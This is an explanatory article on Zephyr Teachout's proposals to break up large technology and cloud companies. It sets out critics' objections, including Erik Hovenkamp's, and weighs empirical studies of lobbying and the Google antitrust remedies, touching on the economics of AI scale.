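# Criticisms of Zephyr Teachout's plan to break up technology and AI companies, and her replies

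## What does Teachout want to break up, and why?

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University in New York, wants Congress to break up the largest American technology companies. A breakup is a law or court order that splits one company into separately owned companies, usually through divestiture, the forced sale of part of a company. In 2020 she targeted Amazon, Google, Facebook and Apple. Since 2025 she has also targeted the owners of the cloud, the rented data centres that artificial intelligence depends on.

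Teachout studied corruption before she turned to monopoly. Her earlier book *Corruption in America* covers the history of corruption and *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision that freed corporate spending on elections. She belongs to the anti-monopoly movement, also called neo-Brandeisian after the judge Louis Brandeis, which wants antitrust law to limit private power as well as economic harm. American courts now hold that a company with monopoly power, however large, breaks the law only if it has also acted against competition. Most of Teachout's proposals would remove that condition.

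### Size caps

A size cap is a legal limit on how large a company may be, whether or not it has broken the law. Teachout argued for one when her main concern was banks. In The Baseline Scenario's *The Need for New Antitrust Laws* (2009), a blog post written after the bank bailouts, James Kwak quoted her case for a "too big to exist" antitrust law. Kwak thought existing statutes were unlikely to achieve this, because the four largest banks held about 60% of the system's assets and that was not concentrated enough to interest the Justice Department. A commenter under the post, evidently Teachout herself, was still working out whether the law should measure size by revenue or by something else.

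Teachout kept the cap in her later work. *Economics or Populism?* (2026), a hostile account of the movement by Cornell law professor Erik Hovenkamp, cites a 2014 manuscript in which she proposed a cap on the size of firms. It also cites her book *Break 'Em Up* (2020) for statutory limits on company size (pp. 216–17) and for breaking up large firms (pp. 213, 216). The figure of 60 or more pieces for Amazon comes from the book's reviewer in The New Republic and should not be treated as her plan.

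Facebook took in $70.7 billion in 2019. If Congress had set a hypothetical cap of $50 billion on annual revenue, Facebook would have had to shed businesses bringing in at least $20.7 billion, even if no court had ever found it at fault. Senator Ted Kennedy's 1979 bill, which Teachout has held up as an example of lost ambition, was milder. It would have banned mergers between companies with more than $2 billion in assets or sales, but it would not have made any existing giant smaller.

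### One line of business

In 2020 Teachout wrote twice to a House antitrust subcommittee that was investigating the big four technology companies. In her April submission, Teachout (2020) argued that case-by-case enforcement would not decentralise these markets quickly enough. She asked Congress for a "single line of business" rule requiring each of the very biggest technology companies to pick its primary business and leave all others. Amazon would have to stop storing and shipping goods for its marketplace sellers, and stop lending to them. Facebook would lose Messenger and WhatsApp, and Google would lose Google Shopping.

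Testifying in October, Teachout (2020) added that Google had "no business owning" YouTube or Google Flights, that Amazon should not sell its own brands on its own platform, and that Apple should not compete with the apps that depend on it. Her example was Screen Time, Apple's tool for limiting phone use. When Apple introduced the tool, it removed rival parental-control apps from its store. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, told Congress that the reason was children's privacy and security. Representative Lucy McBath replied that Apple had later let the rivals back in without privacy changes. Teachout argued that a company that runs a marketplace and also sells its own products there will keep favouring itself, so the law should remove the incentive instead of addressing each case separately.

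That reasoning supports structural separation, a rule that the owner of a platform or infrastructure may not also own businesses that depend on it. Teachout treats this as more or less the same as the single-line rule, but the single-line rule goes much further. Separation would take Amazon's own brands off its marketplace, where they compete with other sellers' goods, but it gives no obvious reason to make Amazon give up film production. The single-line rule would make Amazon give up both, as well as its cloud business, because Teachout listed films and cloud computing among the ventures Amazon had added to its marketplace. The single-line rule addresses conflicts of interest but doesn't limit a company's size within one line of business, so Facebook could probably keep Instagram, which is also social media.

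The plan would also need a way to decide which companies are big enough to qualify. Teachout suggested looking at a company's revenue, its role in collecting and selling data, and its reach among consumers. As a model, she offered a California definition that covers online marketplaces with more than 200 million active customer accounts. That definition fits Amazon, but Congress would need other wording to cover search engines and social networks.

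She could point to precedents such as the Glass–Steagall Act, which kept commercial and investment banking apart, and Congress's former ban on telephone companies providing video programming in their own territories. Neither required proof of misconduct. They show that Congress can legislate in this way, though it later repealed the telephone ban and another of her examples, a 1935 law on utility holding companies.

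Besides breakups, Teachout asked Congress to ban targeted advertising on essential communications infrastructure, because she thought a smaller Facebook with the same business model would still profit from inflammatory posts. She also wanted legislation to overturn several Supreme Court decisions, including those that make it hard to sue a company for refusing to deal with a rival or for selling below cost to ruin one.

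### The cloud and AI

Teachout (2025) set out her plan for AI's infrastructure in *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, a June 2025 column for The Nation. She wrote that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the cloud market and are using that position to shut out competition in AI. She backed remedies from a report by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly research group whose board she was on when *Break 'Em Up* came out.

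Teachout's immediate remedy is public-utility rules, which require companies to serve all customers on fair and equal terms, often at regulated prices. Amazon, for instance, could no longer charge two customers different amounts for the same computing service, and a public body would oversee its rates. The three companies would then "have to divest their interests" because, she argues, essential services and monopoly ownership cannot coexist. She does not say which part of each company would have to be sold. She objects to one corporation both owning the infrastructure and running services that depend on it. Microsoft could meet that objection by selling either Azure, its cloud business, or the software and AI products that run on Azure.

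The column addresses AI through the companies that own the machines it runs on, and doesn't call for splitting up any company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The Nation's *Zephyr Teachout* (2010), the magazine's running page of her columns, lists a broader demand from October 2025 to break up Big Tech, Big Media and the finance that connects them. In the second half of 2026, her columns turned largely to Paramount's merger with Warner Bros. and the midterm elections, and none has a headline about a new plan for AI companies. Her next book is due in January 2027.

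### From concentration to private government

Teachout's argument for all these proposals starts from the idea that when a market has few companies, the people who depend on them lose the ability to walk away. In *Break 'Em Up* she defines a monopoly as any company with "so much power that it sets the terms of an interaction". This is deliberately much looser than the textbook definition, which requires a single seller. She notes that Standard Oil had only 65% of the oil market when the government broke it up in 1911. On her definition, a poultry processor is a monopolist to a farmer who has no other route to market, because the processor can dictate the feed, the lighting and the dimensions of the chicken house.

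Teachout then argues that power of this kind is a form of government. *Market Structure and Political Law* (2014), which she wrote with Lina Khan, later chair of the Federal Trade Commission, matched the conduct of large companies to three jobs that people normally give to the state: setting policy, regulating markets and taxing. A fourth category, "dominance", covered the remaining political effects. Teachout and Khan granted that not every company does all of these things, but argued that Bank of America and Exxon govern people's lives in a way that a local ice cream shop does not.

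Perhaps Teachout's best example is Amazon's handling of patent disputes, which she described to Congress in April 2020. A patent owner who thinks a product on Amazon's marketplace infringes the patent deposits $4,000. If the seller doesn't contest the claim, Amazon removes the product and returns the deposit. Otherwise, the seller also deposits $4,000, and a lawyer chosen by Amazon reads the written arguments and decides. The loser's deposit pays the lawyer. Neither side can appeal or demand the other's documents. Amazon is therefore doing a court's job while having a commercial interest in what is sold on its marketplace.

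Teachout concedes that many companies affect people's lives without governing them. In an interview about the book with Andy Fitch, she said that her side still needs theories and models to identify the point at which a supplier begins to rule. Her working test seems to be whether anyone can realistically opt out. She told Fitch that a seller of shoes or books can no more avoid Amazon than a city dweller can avoid the sidewalk. Difficulty in opting out is a matter of degree, so the case for treating Amazon differently from any other large shop depends on how difficult it must be before a company counts as governing.

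Private companies can also use their power to influence the state. A big company gains more than a small one from the same favourable change in the law, so it has more reason to spend money pursuing it. According to *Corporate Rules and Political Rules* (2014), Open to Debate's one-sentence summary of the manuscript that Hovenkamp cites, Teachout's models suggest "significant economies of scale in the production of political power". Economies of scale are falling costs per unit as a firm produces more, and they usually count in favour of large firms. Teachout counts them as a harm here because the product is political influence. Evidence about how companies behave could disprove this part of her argument, but the claim that Amazon governs its sellers doesn't depend on whether Amazon lobbies.

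She concludes that the law should disperse such power before anyone abuses it. She compares this with campaign finance, where the state can either limit donations in advance or try to catch each bribe afterwards, and she thinks limits work far better. But if society truly needs a single firm in some field, she told Fitch, the state should regulate it heavily or even nationalise it rather than break it up.

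### Amazon's fees as a private tax

Teachout's most concrete argument is about Amazon's fees. She told the subcommittee in writing that Amazon's double role as marketplace and shipper lets it charge sellers "an average of 30% per sale". At that rate, a seller pays $15 on a $50 pair of shoes. In her spoken testimony, as reported in Fordham Law News' *‘Dangerous for Democracy’* (2020), she put the fee at "as much as 30%" and called it a form of private tax. The first figure is an average and the second is a maximum, so they give different pictures of the burden on sellers.

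Teachout calls that a tax and not a price because, in her account, the seller cannot refuse to pay it and has no vote over the people who set it. Sellers who don't use Amazon's own shipping service lose preferred treatment on the marketplace. A separate website offers little escape because, she says, everybody will buy the shoes from Amazon if they cost $50 there and $60 on the seller's own site.

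One weakness in the comparison is that part of the $15 may pay for storage and delivery, which the seller would have to buy anyway. Only the amount above what sellers would pay if they had real alternatives resembles a tax, and Teachout gave the subcommittee no estimate of it. Her remedy would also address only part of that excess. If Amazon's shipping business were separated from its marketplace, sellers could shop around for a carrier, but the marketplace could still charge a high commission until rival marketplaces appeared or a regulator intervened.

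### How courts judge harm now

Courts handle a complaint like this under the consumer welfare principle. It is the test that judges a restraint on competition by whether it leaves consumers, or the firm's other trading partners, worse off. The measure behind it is consumer surplus, which is simply

consumer surplus = valuation − price

where the valuation is the most that a buyer would be willing to pay. In Hovenkamp's example, a buyer who values a glass of wine at $15 and pays $10 gains $5. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains across the market, and people who do not buy count as zero.

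If two more drinkers join the example, one who values the wine at $12 and one at $8, then at a price of $10 the first drinker gains $5, the second gains $2 and the third buys nothing, so consumer welfare is $7. If the wine merchants agree to charge $13, the first drinker's gain shrinks to $2 and the second stops buying, so consumer welfare falls to $2. A restraint that raised the price but also made the wine much better could increase consumer welfare, because drinkers would value the wine more. Courts seldom calculate any of this and instead look at signs such as higher prices or lower output.

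The word "consumer" is slightly misleading, because the same test covers harm to suppliers or workers when the accused companies are buyers. Amazon's sellers are also its trading partners, so a court could in principle count their losses, but only if it first found a restraint such as Amazon forcing its shipping service on them. A company doesn't break antitrust law merely by raising its price or charging a high fee, even though this makes its customers poorer. Teachout objects first to one company being in a position to set the fee at all. In *Democracy and Law in the New American Antitrust*, Teachout (2023) traced the disagreement to how much a person fears private power. Those who fear it want simple rules that the public can read, while those who don't are content to let judges and economists weigh each case.

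## Should antitrust law protect democracy as well as competition?

Erik Hovenkamp thinks that safeguarding democracy is far more important than protecting competition, but that antitrust law should not be used to do it. His March 2026 critique cites Teachout by name for several of the positions he rejects. Against the political case for breakups, he argues that courts could not use "democracy" as a test, that campaign finance and lobbying laws are better tools, that the First Amendment may bar antitrust rules aimed at political influence, and that smaller companies could go on lobbying together, which the law protects. All of Teachout's works discussed here came out before his article, so where they answer his objections, they do so in advance.

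### The case for a narrow test

Hovenkamp defends the consumer welfare principle as a limited tool for helping courts tell harmful restraints from useful ones. The obvious signs of harm can mislead them. When Costco opens in a new town, local grocers lose sales, but shoppers get another option and better deals. The American Bar Association restricts the supply of legal education by accrediting only law schools that meet its requirements, but this may also make law schools better. Asking whether buyers end up better off lets a court consider price, quality and innovation together. Hovenkamp grants that if an eccentric billionaire used his wealth to meddle in politics, breaking up his companies could benefit society. He deliberately leaves that benefit out of the test because he thinks other laws should deal with such meddling.

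Lina Khan has argued that the consumer welfare principle biased antitrust law against enforcement. She pointed to Judge Frank Easterbrook's argument that courts should lean towards acquitting companies, since markets eventually correct a monopoly while a wrong conviction may last indefinitely. Hovenkamp also criticises Easterbrook's argument, but he says it merely became popular at about the same time as the principle. He says judges can apply the principle using newer economics, which treats monopoly as a more serious problem. He agrees that antitrust law is now too permissive, but he wants to reform it while keeping the principle.

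Before the 2020 presidential debates, Teachout reviewed a book by Jonathan Baker, a former Federal Trade Commission official who wanted judges and economists to tighten the existing rules. In her review, *Antitrust Deficit*, she disagreed with him but accepted his evidence that start-ups were declining and that hospital mergers were raising prices. She concluded that the economic approach was failing by its own standard. Baker's evidence supports stricter enforcement, which Hovenkamp also wants, but it doesn't show that antitrust needs a political purpose.

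Her deeper complaint was that antitrust scholars ask judges, rather than Congress, to change the law. In most fields, she wrote, experts who dislike a Supreme Court ruling ask Congress to overturn it. Congress did so in 2009, when it gave women more time to sue over unequal pay. Baker, by contrast, thought the Court had made it too hard to sue over below-cost pricing, but he proposed that courts adjust their presumptions instead of proposing a statute.

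### Can "democracy" decide a case?

Hovenkamp calls the goal of protecting democracy a "blank check". He thinks an official could give any answer about how many breakups democracy needs or which contracts threaten it, and defend it equally well. Lambert and Cooper (2023) make a similar point in *Neo-Brandeisianism's Democracy Paradox*, which criticises the movement without naming Teachout. They note that markets can always be more dispersed until no firms are left to divide, so a policy of dispersal needs some further aim to determine when it should stop.

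Baker worried that judges would start making political rulings in individual cases. Teachout answered that nobody on her side wants this, and that the remedy is for Congress to write better laws. She compared antitrust with the law against bribery, which exists to protect democracy. Nobody would excuse a bribe because it improved efficiency, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show that it damaged the republic. The simple public rules that Teachout called for in 2023 would work the same way. Under a size cap, a court would look up a company's revenue and would not need to discuss democracy.

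This largely answers the complaint about courts, but Hovenkamp anticipated the reply and argues that Congress would face the same problem. Even if democracy is only the background reason for a rule, he argues, it gives Congress no basis for deciding how strict the rule should be. For example, it gives no reason to cap annual revenue at $50 billion rather than $20 billion or $200 billion.

Legislatures do choose numbers like this. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a $1,000 limit on donations to a candidate without making Congress prove that $1,000 was the right figure. But a size cap that is too low might close a factory or raise phone bills, which a donation limit would not do. That risk makes a rough guess harder to accept, and Teachout has conceded that her side's theory of where to draw the line is unfinished.

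Lambert and Cooper also ask who would write the simple rules. Under Khan, the Federal Trade Commission stopped using consumer welfare to judge unfair competition, then proposed to ban nearly all agreements that stop workers from joining a rival. They argue that the commission's reasoning could let unelected officials forbid almost any contract term, which conflicts with the movement's aim of more democracy. This criticism applies less to Teachout than to Khan because Teachout wants Congress in charge, although she also sees the commission as a useful tool when Congress is engaged.

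The plan also depends on Congress. Baker doubted that it would act, because large donors tend to benefit from weak enforcement. Teachout replied that labour lawyers don't stop proposing statutes for that reason, and that "realism need not mean defeatism". Yet by her own account, monopolies already pay Congress to ignore their conduct, which makes the plan less likely to pass but doesn't affect whether it is a good one.

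### Would other laws do the job better?

Hovenkamp would rather regulate lobbying and political donations directly than break up productive companies. He compares breakups to a city that responds to speeding near a school by banning every car that can exceed 25 miles per hour, when it could fine the speeding drivers instead.

In a 2023 article, three years before this criticism, Teachout described opponents who assume that only campaign finance law can deal with private threats to democracy. She had already rejected that assumption in 2014, when she subtitled her manuscript on corporate size *Antitrust as Campaign Finance Reform*. Her concern there, according to Open to Debate's summary, was that large companies have a stronger motive to change the law. A size cap is supposed to weaken that motive, while a donation limit only blocks one way of acting on it.

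Her second answer is stronger. Teachout and Khan argued that recognising corporate power as political power "expands the range of legal tools" available to the state, and their idea of political power included companies governing people directly. No lobbying rule would give a seller the right to appeal when Amazon's chosen lawyer decides a patent dispute. Hovenkamp's political objections are about companies' influence over the state, so they do not address this claim. Lambert and Cooper do, saying that bright-line rules merely put people under a different authority, one that may use force. Teachout would probably reply that voters can remove Congress but not Amazon, though this holds only for rules that Congress itself has written.

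### Free speech and the right to lobby together

Hovenkamp admits that rulings such as *Citizens United* make it hard to regulate political money directly, but he argues that breakups would face the same problem. If Congress capped company size to reduce political influence, he says, the Supreme Court "may well" treat the cap as a restraint on speech. In *Buckley*, the Court held that restricting some speakers to strengthen the voice of others is "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

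He is right to hedge, because the cases he relies on concern campaign money and lobbying, and none of them struck down a limit on company size. After a breakup, each new company could still publish, lobby and donate as it liked. *Buckley* also accepted donation limits as a guard against corruption, and Teachout thinks of size caps the same way, although the Court has since narrowed corruption to something close to trading money for official favours. A cap would be safest if Congress justified it by the power companies hold over sellers and customers. Anyone challenging the cap would certainly quote the subtitle of Teachout's manuscript.

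The last objection is that companies could still lobby together after a breakup, under a rule called Noerr-Pennington immunity, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. In the first, railroads had campaigned together for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, does not apply to efforts to persuade the government. The second case confirmed that this protects competitors acting together, whatever their motive. Two cloud companies that would break the law by agreeing on prices may still jointly hire a lobbyist to ask for a subsidy. If Congress split Amazon into four companies, the four could fund one trade association to ask for the same things as before.

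Hovenkamp gives the example of the National Association of Realtors, which was the second-biggest spender on federal lobbying from 1999 to 2017, although estate agents work in an extremely unconcentrated market. Teachout's theory of private government does not answer this objection, but her claim that large companies have stronger motives to lobby might, if it is true.

### Does concentration lead to more lobbying?

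In August 2020, a week after the heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google had testified to Congress, Teachout debated Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at MIT, on whether Washington should break up Big Tech. Teachout said the threat to democracy was greatest in Big Tech because of its "surveillance-based business models and control over the means of communication and commerce". According to MPR News' *Intelligence Squared debate*, McAfee answered, "I fundamentally disagree that democracy is incompatible with large, powerful companies." He added that nobody had proven the two incompatible and that these companies had no "stranglehold" on people's ability to communicate. They differed partly over the burden of proof, since McAfee wanted evidence of harm before acting and Teachout wants limits in place before the harm occurs.

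Two research teams have since looked for evidence. In *Testing Political Antitrust* (2023), Princeton political scientist Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani, Teachout's colleague at Fordham, assembled nearly a million records of federal lobbying from 1999 to 2017. They thank Teachout for comments on the article. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. They calculated one score for each sector from its sales and another from its lobbying spending.

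The scores for economic and political concentration had a slightly negative relationship in all eight of the main models, and it was statistically significant in three. If economic concentration produced political concentration, the relationship should be positive. Concentrated sectors also did not spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying.

The sector comparison is crude, though. Eight of the 20 sectors, including manufacturing, had no usable economic data, and those eight account for about 40% of the lobbying money. The other 12 are very large. "Information", for example, contains more than 79,000 firms, so one company's dominance of internet search would barely change the sector's score.

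McCarty and Shahshahani therefore also examined individual companies, using 76,324 yearly observations of listed firms. When a firm's revenue rose by 1%, its lobbying rose by about 0.5% to 0.7%, and this relationship was almost exactly the same for the four largest firms in a sector as for the rest. Large companies spend more on lobbying than small ones, but they spend less for each dollar of revenue, which counts against Teachout and Khan's claim that their influence is "disproportionate". After 2010, for example, Apple often had the highest revenue of the six technology companies in the study, but it usually spent less on lobbying than all of them except Twitter. Google's lobbying spending rose from nothing before 2003 to more than $22 million in its peak year.

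Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, asked what happens when concentration changes suddenly. They followed American companies through mergers over the same 19 years, measuring the merging firms' combined lobbying before and after each deal. One method compared changes around each merger, controlling for slow-moving trends. The other used economy-wide merger waves, which affect some kinds of company more than others, to reduce the risk that a company's private plans caused both the merger and the lobbying.

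Using both methods, Cowgill and colleagues found that lobbying spending rose after an average merger by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or roughly 15% to 35%. The chance that a company set up its first in-house lobbying team rose by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points, and only 8% of companies had lobbied at all when the data began. The effects were larger when the merging companies were big or came from the same industry. The evidence that mergers increased campaign donations was weaker. The researchers found little sign that companies had increased their lobbying beforehand to get their deals approved.

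Their explanation is that rivals who win a favourable regulation may lose the gain by cutting prices to compete with each other, so none of them has much reason to pay for lobbying. After a merger, the companies keep more of the gain.

Hovenkamp says the two studies are compatible, because mergers can increase lobbying even if other things, such as heavy regulation, explain most of the difference between industries. He is right about the sector results, but the company results are harder to reconcile. If lobbying grows by only 0.5% to 0.7% for each 1% increase in revenue, a company formed by merging two equal companies, with their combined revenue, should spend about 19% to 30% less on lobbying than the two spent separately. Cowgill and colleagues found an increase. Their before-and-after comparison is the better guide to the effects of a change in market structure.

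The same arithmetic in reverse would predict more lobbying after a breakup. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank that opposes the movement, makes this prediction in *Oops It Turns Out Aggressive Antitrust Would Increase Business Lobbying* (2023). The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly think tank, reached the opposite conclusion from case studies of particular industries, including oil. Its 2021 announcement, *Economic Liberties Reveals New Link Between Concentration and Corporate Lobbying*, reported that lobbying tended to grow three to four years after an industry became more concentrated and to shrink after it became more competitive. Both think tanks have a side in the dispute, and a few chosen industries are weak evidence for a general rule.

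A breakup may not reverse a merger's effect on lobbying. Cowgill and colleagues found that once a company had an in-house lobbying team, it lobbied in 87% of the six-month periods that followed. Splitting such a company might therefore leave two lobbying teams instead of one.

The merger results weaken Hovenkamp's point about trade associations. If associations merely replaced the lobbying that separate companies would otherwise do, the associations' spending should fall as companies merge, but it rose. Small companies may lawfully lobby together, but they seem to have less reason to pay for it.

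So Teachout has some evidence for her claim about motive, but very little that the benefit would be as large as she expects. An extra $140,000 to $360,000 a year is small beside Google's budget, although the effect on a giant would probably be larger than average. Both datasets end in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so they can't show how the AI boom has changed political spending. Lobbying money is also an imperfect measure of influence because it leaves out other channels that Teachout and Khan list, including jobs for former officials, funding for policy research, and the fear that a company is too big to be allowed to fail.

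### One merger, decided both ways

A hypothetical merger shows where the disagreement matters. Three cloud storage companies each have a third of the market. Two merge, and the merged company cuts its monthly price from $10 to $9 for a million customers. Customers now have two providers instead of three.

Hovenkamp would begin with the customers' gain, which is $1 million a month, or $12 million a year, if quality stays the same. He would then ask whether the gain will last, because he accepts that markets with few sellers are often not very competitive. The merger would raise the concentration index from about 3,333 to 5,556, far into the range that American merger guidelines have called highly concentrated. If the price rose to $11 after a year, customers would lose in the second year everything they had gained in the first. He would probably allow the merger if the companies proved that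 it caused the saving and that the remaining rival would keep the price down. Otherwise he would block it.

Teachout would want a rule that blocked the merger in advance, without waiting for the forecast. Customers who disliked the merged company's terms would have only one alternative, and she would count that as a loss even at $9. A million customers paying $9 a month bring in $108 million a year, so a cap on company size set in the billions of dollars would allow the merger unless the companies had large businesses elsewhere. Only a rule based on market share or the number of competitors would block it. McCarty and Shahshahani complain that Teachout and Khan often fail to separate the power that comes from sheer size from the power that comes from dominating a market, and here that distinction decides whether the merger goes through.

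Lobbying could also wipe out the customers' whole gain if the merged company used its extra political effort to win a regulation that let it charge one dollar more. That would harm consumers, so even Hovenkamp's test could count it in principle. Cowgill and colleagues suggested in *Political Power and Market Power*, a VoxEU column on their findings, that merger guidelines could take lobbying power into account. Officials would then have to predict a company's political success before approving a deal. Hovenkamp thinks this is unworkable, and Teachout's fixed rules are designed to avoid it.

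## Would breakups destroy benefits that only large companies can provide?

A big company can often charge less than a small one, or offer something better, because it is big. Hovenkamp bases his economic objection to the anti-monopoly movement on this point. Economies of scale let a large firm spread its fixed costs over more customers, and network effects make some services more valuable to each user as more people use them. He argues that most big firms became big by offering people something they wanted, so a law against size would take those benefits away. It would also discourage investment, because a company that puts money into a risky technology hopes to grow large. He would still punish companies that grow by breaking the law.

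### What scale buys

His main example is music licensing. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), CBS sued two organisations that pool the rights to songs by thousands of musicians and sell access to the whole library for a single fee, which CBS called price-fixing. The Supreme Court refused to condemn the pools automatically, because they spared broadcasters from bargaining with every rights holder. If 500 radio stations wanted to play songs by 2,000 writers, they might need 500 × 2,000 = 1,000,000 contracts without a pool, but only 2,500 if each station and each writer signed once with a pool. The pools also made the licensing market far more concentrated, so a policy of opposing concentration for its own sake would have stopped them.

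The example is an argument against forbidding all concentration, but Teachout told Fitch that she would regulate a necessary monopoly instead of breaking it up. The music pools have been regulated in a similar way. Both have operated under antitrust decrees since 1941, and a federal judge can now set the fee when a pool and a broadcaster cannot agree.

How much a breakup law would discourage investment depends on the rule. Under the hypothetical $50 billion cap on annual revenue, a start-up would have almost as much reason to invest as before. But if a company with $49 billion in revenue took on a project that added $5 billion a year, it would have to sell businesses that bring in $4 billion. Its shareholders would receive the sale price, so they would lose only part of the gain. The cap would mostly deter the largest companies, which are best able to pay for the most expensive projects.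 The single-line rule would deter companies from investing in new lines of business. Google built its Chrome browser from nothing and has spent billions on it, which a company confined to search could not have done. Hovenkamp's support for the investment claim is indirect, since he cites his earlier work on whether the law should force companies to deal with rivals.

### Would Amazon have to stop selling its own products?

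Hovenkamp warns that structural separation would stop Amazon from selling its own products, Apple and Google from offering their own apps in their app stores, Microsoft from selling Office, and Nintendo from selling its Mario games. He attributes the policy to Lina Khan and does not cite Teachout for it.

In Amazon's case, Hovenkamp warns against something close to what Teachout (2020) asked for in *Testimony of Zephyr Teachout, Fordham Law School*. But another company could buy Amazon's own brands and keep selling them, on Amazon or elsewhere. If an Amazon battery is cheap because the factory is efficient, the new owner could match the price. If it is cheap because Amazon gives it the best place in the search results free of charge, the price might rise, but that free placement is the favouritism Teachout wants to end. Her single-line rule would go further than what Hovenkamp warns against.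 If Amazon chose to be a marketplace, it would probably have to stop all its own retailing, including reselling goods it buys from other makers.

The last items on his list apply less well to her plan. Nintendo was not among her four targets in 2020. She added Microsoft in 2025, but it could keep Office if it sold its cloud business instead.

The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), which campaigns for lower taxes and limited government, objected to separation right after Teachout testified. Its article *Bad Moon Rising?* names her among those who at least partly supported separation. The article repeats an argument from Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses. He points out that Target, Walmart and Costco all sell their own brands beside other companies' goods, often at lower prices, and that lawmakers are not trying to stop them. The comparison is fair for shoppers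 but weaker for suppliers, because a biscuit maker that Target drops can try Walmart, while Teachout argues that online sellers have no real alternative to Amazon.

NTU also complained that none of the witnesses had a remedy for the effects of breakups on jobs, users, or the improvements that merged companies had developed together. Teachout doesn't offer one in her 2025 column on the cloud either.

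Two debates in December 2025 addressed similar questions, though Teachout took part in neither. In both, Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project argued for breakups and Geoffrey Manne, president of the International Center for Law & Economics, argued against them. The motion in Reason's *Is It Time To Break Up Big Tech?* was that the government should break up companies such as Amazon, Meta and Google to protect workers, suppliers, consumers and democratic institutions. The other debate had two speakers on each side. Open to Debate's *Tech Titans or Tyrants* (2025) summarises the case against breakups there as being that they could make products worse for users, slow innovation and "disrupt integrated ecosystems people rely on".

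An integrated ecosystem is a benefit of common ownership, the kind of benefit economists call an economy of scope. Apple's phone and watch, for example, work well together partly because one company designs both. A company's size neither guarantees this advantage nor rules it out. Structural separation mainly threatens economies of scope, while a size cap also threatens economies of scale. Critics who don't distinguish between the two policies may overstate the harm separation would do.

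### Two illegal monopolies and no breakup

One U.S. federal judge recently found that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search, and another found that it had done so in advertising technology, but neither ordered a breakup.

In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to make Google sell Chrome, which accounts for about 20% of American searches. His reasons were partly legal. His court may split up a company only if there is a clear causal link between its illegal conduct and its monopoly, and Google also owed its position to better search results and steady innovation. Google's illegal conduct was signing exclusive contracts with phone makers, carriers and browser companies, and did not include owning Chrome.

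Mehta also thought that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". Chrome relies on Google's systems to sign users in, store their data and warn them about dangerous websites, and he doubted that a buyer could replace these without making the browser worse. This supports the claim that a separation can hurt consumers, but much of the testimony he cited came from Google's head of Chrome and a computer scientist testifying for Google. In *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, blames the enforcers for not assembling the engineers to answer Google. He also asks why separating Google's software would take so long if its AI is as good at rewriting code as Google advertises.

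AI was one of Mehta's reasons for not banning the payments Google makes to be the default search engine, which came to more than $26 billion in 2021, though it was not among his reasons for sparing Chrome. He feared that a ban would raise phone prices and might put the browser company Mozilla out of business. He also cited a study that estimated that making Microsoft's Bing the default on desktop browsers would leave consumers much worse off, because many people who prefer Google would never switch back. He wrote that allowing the payments was "more palatable" than before because AI companies were raising hundreds of billions of dollars to build products that could challenge search. AI also led him to broaden his order, which bars Google from signing exclusive deals for its Gemini chatbot and requires it to share some search data with qualified rivals, including AI developers.

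In the advertising case, AI counted against a breakup. The government wanted Google to sell AdX, its exchange for online ads, and DFP, the software with which websites manage their ad space. Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order the sales in September 2026. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) reports that Brinkema found a split too complex, thought that rules on data sharing and compatibility would achieve the same result, and faulted the government for not having secured a buyer. She added that AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web. The National Law Review reported that the government's lawyers had rejected the idea that AI would soon disrupt these markets. AdExchanger's *Google Won't Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business* reports that Brinkema had also worried during the trial about small publishers that use DFP for free.

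AI has not yet shrunk Google. AdExchanger put Google's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $127.6 billion, 25% more than a year earlier. Barry Lynn, a Teachout ally who runs the Open Markets Institute, called the two remedies "cowardice".

The cases bear out Teachout's warning in 2020 that case-by-case enforcement would not decentralise these markets quickly. The search case against Google began that October and ended almost five years later without a sale of Chrome. However, the cases don't show that a sale would have been wise. Congress could remove the causation test by passing a law, but someone would still have to separate Chrome from Google's systems.

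Leaving a company whole also has a drawback, because a court then has to supervise it. A monitor will oversee Brinkema's rules for six years. The Justice Department (2025) argued in its brief that only a structural remedy would keep the court from becoming a "central planner" of the industry. Teachout's public-utility rules for the cloud would need similar supervision, with no end date.

### Which parts of AI need scale?

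Training an AI model is a fixed cost, so the average cost of serving each user falls as the number of users grows:

average cost = training cost ÷ users + cost of serving one user

Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train and $20 a year to run for each user. With 100 million users, the average cost per user in the first year is $10 + $20 = $30. If Congress split the developer into four companies, each with 25 million users and its own $1 billion model, the average would be $40 + $20 = $60. Competition might push the four companies to find cheaper methods, but they would start with twice the cost per user.

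At the 2025 hearing on Google's remedies, a witness from OpenAI confirmed that the company had just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by the time of the search trial in 2023. These investments cover much more than one training run or data centre, but they suggest how much money it takes to compete with the leading AI companies.

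Companies further down the chain need far less. Perplexity, for example, sells an AI answer service built on models that companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have already trained. Investors valued it at $1 billion in spring 2024 and $9 billion that December.

A developer without enough data centres of its own has to rent computing power from companies that may also be its competitors. Microsoft has supplied OpenAI with computing, invested in it, licensed its models and competed with ChatGPT through its own chatbot, Copilot. Teachout, relying on the Open Markets Institute, says the big three cloud companies make switching providers needlessly difficult. A developer that cannot easily switch is in a weak position if its supplier starts to favour its own AI. Developers may also need other inputs from competitors. OpenAI once asked Google for access to its search results so that ChatGPT could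 check its answers against them, and Google declined.

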